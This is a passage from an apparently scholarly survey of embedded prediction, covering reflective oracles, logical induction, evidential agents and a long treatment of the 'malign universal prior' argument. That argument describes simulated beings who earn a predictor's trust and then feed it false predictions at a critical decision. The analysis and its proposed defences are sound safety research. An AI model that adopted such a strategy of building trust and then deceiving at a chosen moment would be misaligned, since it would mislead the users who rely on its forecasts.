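A predictor that can find itself in the world may also have to predict others like it. Two Bayesian agents that interact can rely on the convergence theorem if each one's mixture includes the other's actual behaviour, a condition called a "grain of truth". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why this condition is hard to meet. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's hypotheses, a designer can add it. But the second agent then makes different predictions and may choose a different policy, which may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. Adding that policy changes the first agent, and so on. The hypotheses therefore have to include, from the start, agents that reason with those same hypotheses.

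Solomonoff's original mixture cannot do this, since it covers computable environments and the agents that use it are uncomputable. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, called a reflective oracle. Like the halting oracle described earlier, it is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, but the programs may use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints a 1 with probability above some number p. If the program always prints a 0 or a 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

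The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always giving the same answer would make that answer false. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem similar to the one John Nash used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium.

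A predictor with this oracle can average over every world that a program with the oracle could produce. Such programs can compute the predictor's own predictions, so these worlds include ones that contain the predictor. Putnam's diagonal argument no longer leads to endless failure. A world that looks up the predictor's probabilities and outputs the less likely bit is one of the hypotheses, so the predictor can make only a limited number of large errors in it. After that, the predictor gives each bit a probability of 1/2, and the world's behaviour approaches that of a fair coin. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents that act, and showed that one such oracle is limit-computable.

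These results assume that all the agents share one oracle. Many different oracles fit the definition, and the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the agents reach in a game with several. The oracle also sits outside the world and answers without using any resources. It therefore solves the problem of predicting equally powerful agents, but does not account for an agent's computer overheating or breaking.

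### Logical induction

A predictor without an oracle has to be uncertain about the results of calculations it cannot finish. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Soares wrote in 2015 that a satisfactory theory of such uncertainty did not yet exist. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in 2016, called logical induction.

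A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a separate process gradually lists theorems. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true and 0 if false. A "trader" is an efficient program that chooses what to buy and sell at each day's prices. The inductor must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

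Suppose that no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits of π at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If the inductor priced each sentence "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" at 0.08, a trader could buy one share in each. About a tenth of the shares would pay out, for an average profit of 0.02 per share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The prices have to approach 0.1 to prevent this, even though each sentence is definitely true or false.

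Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day, it considers a longer list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. Because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the price, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. For instance, if a trader buys below 0.5 and sells above it, the algorithm can set the price at 0.5.

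"Logical Induction" proves that the inductor's prices converge to consistent probabilities. The inductor also learns to give probabilities close to 1 to any series of theorems that an efficient program can list, often long before it could prove them. If we add symbols for an observation sequence about which the axioms imply nothing, the inductor's limiting probabilities for that sequence dominate Solomonoff's prior M. An agent that used them would therefore lose at most a constant number of bits more than M does. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because the inductor never reaches those limiting probabilities on any particular day.

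The theory needs no oracle, which is a large advance for embedded predictors. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long learning takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory also doesn't specify which worlds to consider or how to find the observer in them.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues include the agent's behaviour in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns joint probabilities to everything the agent will observe and do. The agent uses a single mixture for policies and environments, rather than separate ones as in Self-AIXI, so its own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

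In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's decision can depend on whether it treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the two choices as independent defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a near-copy, the agent might expect it to make the same choice with probability 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the agent cooperates.

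This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects count, so an agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues argue for the evidential approach on the grounds that embedded agents resemble one another, for example because they share a design.

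The universal prior builds in this expectation. If two agents each need a 500-bit program, describing them separately takes 1,000 bits. If they are identical, one program and a short instruction to use it twice are enough. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior there is always some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, so each is evidence about the other.

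Their main result about behaviour assumes a grain of truth. Under this assumption, they prove that the agents come to play what they call a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities. Otherwise, the agents may keep false beliefs about actions they never take, as AIXI can.

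Meulemans and colleagues introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles, to supply the grain of truth. It covers all computable universes and can also reason consistently about universes whose agents use the inductor. They prove that such an inductor exists, but Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute it, because it learns every computable universe.

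The framework removes one of the assumptions that Bensinger criticised. The agent no longer assumes that its future actions will follow from its present memories, so its hypotheses can include a universe in which a blow to its hardware changes its later behaviour. It still has to find evidence favouring such a universe before the blow happens. The framework also still treats history as a series of turns, each with one action and one observation, so it assumes the boundary between agent and world that Soares wanted a theory to explain.

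## Hypotheses that contain agents trying to influence the predictions

A program that predicts observations by simulating a world also simulates anyone who lives there. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that some of these inhabitants would try to influence people who rely on the universal prior, and that the prior may therefore be "malign". Mark Xu set out the argument at greater length in 2020.

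Beings inside a program can affect a mathematical object like M, because what the program prints can depend on what they do. Suppose a program simulates a world and prints a 1 for each year a certain hill has a tower on it, and a 0 for every other year. If the inhabitants control whether the tower stands, they control what the program prints, and therefore which sequence its weight supports.

### The argument in six steps

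1. Some short programs simulate worlds with simple laws for an enormous number of steps. M counts only a program's length, so the running time costs nothing.
2. Intelligent life arises in some of these worlds and comes to control much of them.
3. Some of these beings care about what happens outside their own world. They discover that their laws are simple, and infer that programs simulating their world have a substantial weight in the universal prior.
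4. They work out which places in their world a short program would be most likely to read as its output, and take control of those places.
5. They work out what people elsewhere are likely to observe before using the universal prior to make an important decision. They write those observations in the places they control, so some programs that simulate their world predict these people's observations correctly.
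6. When the important decision comes, they write something false that will make the people act as the beings want.

Only the point about running time follows from the definition of M. The rest of step 1 and all of step 2 are guesses about how simple a world with life can be. Step 3 is mostly a guess about motives, and steps 4 to 6 are guesses about what very advanced beings could do.

One rough estimate for the first two steps uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. It allows 6 bytes for the rule, 8 bytes for a starting pattern of 64 cells and 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. But nobody has shown that a starting pattern that small can lead to intelligent life, and the same estimate gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

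### Comparing the weights

The beings' program need not be longer than a program that simply describes our world, even though it has to describe their world as well as predict ours. The ordinary program also needs its location rule, which must pick out one sensor from everything in its world. The beings only consider places where someone is about to base an important decision on the universal prior, so they have far fewer candidates to choose from.

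In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor calls this the "anthropic update" and notes that Solomonoff induction cannot make it on its own. The table shows how this update could decide the comparison. It reuses the earlier example's figures of 1,000 bits for the laws of our world and 300 for finding the observer. The other figures are invented.

| Part of the description | Ordinary program (bits) | Beings' program (bits) |
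|---|---|---|
| Laws of our world | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finding the observer | 300 | 50 |
| The beings' own world | none | 200 |
| The place where they write | none | 30 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that they try | none | 10 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,290 |

The result depends on whether the bits saved in the second row outnumber those added in the last three. By the defenders' estimates, if between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a prior based on a suitable machine, and one decision in a thousand is important, concentrating on those cases saves about 30 to 40 bits. That is less than even the 128 bits in the Game of Life example. The argument therefore needs a large further saving from the difficulty of finding one sensor in a universe, and nobody knows how to calculate that saving.

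### The cost of one false prediction

Suppose the figures in the table are right and the two programs agree on every observation until a certain day. The beings' program starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary one, and this ratio holds while they agree. If they then disagree about the next bit, and no other program matters, the agent gives the ordinary program's prediction a probability of 1/1,025. When that prediction comes true, the agent loses about 10 bits and permanently rules out the beings' program.

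This is consistent with the regret bound, which limits the agent's total loss to 1,300 bits more than the ordinary program's. Before the disagreement, the programs that fit the observations have a combined weight of about 2⁻¹²⁹⁰, so the agent has already lost about 1,290 bits. The false prediction adds the remaining 10 bits.

If the rival weight were instead spread over programs that first predicted wrongly on different days, the agent could make up to ten milder errors, assigning the true bit a probability of about 1/2 each time. The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, so the beings could wait for the right moment to cause them.

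Log loss also doesn't measure what is at stake. Suppose the agent's user makes a million decisions that each risk $1 and one that risks $1 billion. An error on the last costs 1,000 times as much as errors on all the others together, though each error may add the same number of bits to the agent's log loss. Hutter's limit on losses from decisions doesn't rule out losing the $1 billion either. If losses are scaled so that $1 billion counts as 1, the limit for a 1,300-bit hypothesis is about 1,800, or $1.8 trillion, even if someone who knew the truth would lose nothing.

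### Would more data remove the rival?

The convergence theorem implies that the beings in these hypotheses cannot mislead the agent forever in a computable environment. Critics infer that an agent would be safe if it had enough data before its first important decision.

But the beings can predict a billion observations correctly, which keeps their hypothesis ahead of the others, and then predict the next one incorrectly. The user also cannot calculate how much data would be enough. The worry is greatest for decisions whose results the user never sees, or sees too late. Defenders of the argument accept that the problem matters little if the user gets feedback on every important decision and can recover from mistakes.

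A counting argument limits how often the agent should expect a departure. Fewer than 2²⁰ moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so moments that a program can pick out with a short description become rarer as the observations continue. This is also why the predicted ends of the world were rare in the sunrise example. Unfortunately, a turning point in history may have a short description.

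The convergence theorem also assumes that the predictions do not affect the observations, which is often false when people act on the predictions. Some critics therefore think malign hypotheses result from the problem of embedded prediction, and expect them to disappear once someone solves it. Defenders doubt this because, even with a reflective oracle, the predictor's hypotheses would include worlds whose inhabitants want to mislead it.

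### Could the beings carry it out?

One objection to step 4 is that the beings can never see what their program prints, because the machine's output tape is write-only and nothing printed there changes the simulated world. For every program that prints a 1 when some event happens, another of the same length prints a 0. Even a small machine might have 80 output instructions with three options each. That gives 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that the beings could not reduce by studying their world.

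The defenders answer that the beings only have to do better than an ordinary camera on Earth, which also occupies a tiny share of the possible output rules. Suppose a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all rules read that camera, while a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in a world. Beings who control those events then have 2⁴⁰⁰ times as much weight. They could also write in many places at once. Uncertainty about which symbol is which only halves their weight (a loss of 1 bit), because one choice covers the whole sequence. The fractions are arbitrary, but the answer shows that the beings don't need to know the right place for certain.

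A harder objection concerns step 5. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that M is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate people who use a computable substitute. But anyone who needs answers on time will probably choose a substitute that favours fast programs, which would give little weight to a program that must run a whole universe before it prints anything useful. On this view, the beings cannot reason about M well enough to benefit from their influence on it, and they cannot influence the practical predictors they are able to reason about.

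The beings would also have to simulate a predictor that runs a copy of their own world. If simulating one year of that copy takes them 1,000 years, they will not see what they wrote in year 5,000 until year 5,000,000, when they can no longer change it.

One commenter replies that the beings could reason about the predictor without running it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can also plan well while treating an opponent's distant moves as random. nostalgebraist answers that small errors in an approximation may grow. The beings' approximate predictor contains beings who use a cruder approximation, which contains others with an even cruder one, and nobody has shown that this series converges.

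A reflective oracle would remove the need for approximations, but its answers might not give the beings any information. If the beings always do the opposite of what it predicts, it can only answer at random, and if they do whatever it predicts, many answers may be consistent. In other cases, they could still learn a lot from it. For example, if only 2 of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent, it rules out nearly all of them. Nobody in this exchange offers a formal model of the whole situation, so step 5 remains a conjecture.

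Beings in different worlds would also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out, though a single world with a shorter description could outweigh most of its competitors. If 100 groups cared about the same decision, each could try to influence it with a probability of 1%, which would reduce its weight as much as making its program about 7 bits longer. Competition would make the agent harder to steer but no more accurate, because it would not restore the ordinary program's weight. If half the rival programs in the example predicted one false outcome and half predicted another, the agent would still give the truth a probability of about 1/1,025.

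### Can the user refuse to be influenced?

The beings gain nothing by imitating the observations of someone who will ignore them. If a user firmly decides to ignore them, they might therefore have no reason to start, and some critics conclude that the problem belongs to decision theory. But it is hard for the user to know when to apply this policy. The user might see, for example, that M gives a 99.9% chance of disaster if a new reactor starts up, but would have no separate beliefs to use in checking whether the beings are responsible for that prediction.

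Comparing the stakes as well as the probabilities would help. Suppose the agent thinks its observations are 1,000 times as likely to come from the beings' world as from the ordinary world, but its decision affects 1 unit of value in the beings' world and a billion units in the ordinary world. The ordinary world then contributes about a million times as much to the expected value, so the agent should act as though it were there.

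In a comment on Taylor's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point, but adds that it only moves the problem to the agent's utility function, which must be right for the agent to compare the stakes correctly. If the agent learns its goals by watching and predicting a human teacher, beings who can make its predictions about the teacher wrong can also give it the wrong goals. An agent whose goal is stated only in terms of predicted observations cannot use this defence, because it has no reason to value a correct prediction more in one world than in another.

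### A version without the Solomonoff prior

A more recent version of the argument replaces the universal prior with ordinary reasoning about simulations. Suppose a government asks a very capable forecaster whether its president will later approve of fighting a neighbouring state or of giving up some land. The usual evidence favours fighting. But the forecaster knows that a civilisation could simulate a forecaster at this kind of moment using few resources. If it believes there are 1,000 simulated forecasters for every real one, it assigns probability 1,000/1,001 to being in a simulation.

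The forecaster then predicts whatever the simulators are likely to show it next. If it thinks they would prefer the land to change hands, it predicts that the president will approve of giving the land up. Farmers on that land have much less reason to believe they are being simulated, because simulators who want to influence forecasters don't need to simulate farmers in detail. The forecaster has followed its instruction to predict its own future observations, but the government wanted to know what would happen in the world where the farmers live.

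In this version, the Solomonoff prior is only one way of weighing cases in an infinite universe. This avoids the objections about uncomputable priors and output tapes. But the two versions count simulations differently. Running the same simulation 1,000 times does not multiply its weight in M by 1,000, because M depends on how many bits it takes to specify the observations. So someone could believe simulations are common without believing they dominate M, or the reverse.

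One critic of the original argument used to think that if M assigned high probability to a simulation, its users should too. He changed his mind after noticing that M leaves out the fact that a computer is making the predictions. The ordinary program therefore needs extra bits to distinguish that computer from stars and dust clouds, which lowers its probability, even though the user already knows that no star is running the predictor. The beings' program avoids many of these bits, so its advantage comes partly from a real defect in M. He still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the beings would have to satisfy so many conditions.

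Another defence of the argument is that the defect could arise for any powerful agent, not only one that uses M, if the agent prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason well about what other civilisations want. If so, changing the prior would not be enough to remove the problem.

### Proposed remedies

In a comment, Kosoy divides the task into two parts. The first is to bring the ordinary hypothesis's weight close to that of its rivals, and the second is to act sensibly while all of them remain plausible.

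For the first part, she suggests letting programs refer to the agent's own code in only a few bits. The ordinary program could then find its observer by searching its world for a computer that runs this code. If that took 45 bits instead of 300, the program's total length in the example would fall to 1,045 bits. It would then be 195 bits shorter than the rival, even if the rival needed 0 bits instead of 50 to find the observer.

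Taylor expects a new difficulty. Beings elsewhere in our own universe could build copies of the agent, give each the observations that the original has probably seen, and then send the copies a message of their choosing. If the copies greatly outnumbered the original, the agent would expect to receive that message. The beings could also do this without simulations, by using real planets as "zoos" where people live much as they do on Earth, and interfering just before an important decision.

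The agent could give more weight to copies whose decisions affect more of the universe. But it would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If it wrongly valued some useless region of space, the beings could give their zoos access to that region. Taylor is pessimistic about defining importance correctly before the agent has learned anything about the world.

For the second part, the agent could decline to answer when plausible hypotheses disagree. Suppose it consults every hypothesis with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the weight of the leading hypothesis. In the original example, the ordinary program trails by only 10 bits, so the agent would notice the disagreement and ask for help before any harm occurred. If the program trailed by 200 bits, the agent would not notice. Lowering the threshold to 2⁻²⁰⁰ would admit so many odd hypotheses that the agent might hardly ever answer. The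 method is promising only if the first part has already succeeded.

Another suggestion is to base the choice of universal machine on detailed historical records, so that distant beings cannot guess which prior the agent uses. This would reduce their anthropic update, unless they could also simulate the history or cooperate across many worlds.

### Penalising computation

Simulating a universe takes a very long time, so a speed prior might seem to rule out the beings' program. S_Kt penalizes a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time, so if the beings' program took 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the ordinary one, its 10-bit lead would become a 90-bit deficit.

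Taylor does not expect the speed penalty to work, because a rival program need not simulate the beings in detail. It could use a compact method of reasoning to estimate what they would probably want and write. If that took 2³⁰ steps and the ordinary program took 2⁶⁰ steps to simulate its own world, the speed penalty would increase the rival's lead by 30 bits. A commenter asks how a program could predict what the beings would write without simulating them. The question is fair, because an estimate precise enough to mislead someone may need much of the detail that the program leaves out.

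Strict limits on computation help. An agent that considers only 40-bit programs and runs each for a million steps has no hypothesis large enough to contain a civilisation. With much looser limits, a malign program would have to predict as well as the alternatives while using less computation than the agent. If the agent made the best possible use of its computing time, no such program could outdo it, but practical predictors fall well short of that. The regret bound for limited programs does not rule out the danger either, because a program that predicts correctly until an important decision can stay within the bound.

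The worry could also apply to some neural networks. Taylor says that a convolutional network, which reuses the same parameters at many positions, would have the original problem if it were large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. She reports Christiano's view that networks without such reuse are probably safe. Each step of their computation needs its own parameters, so a long calculation requires a long description, and a few bits are not enough to specify a network that simulates a universe. Defenders and critics largely agree that the argument has little bearing on today's predictors, which do not search through simple universes to find out where they are.
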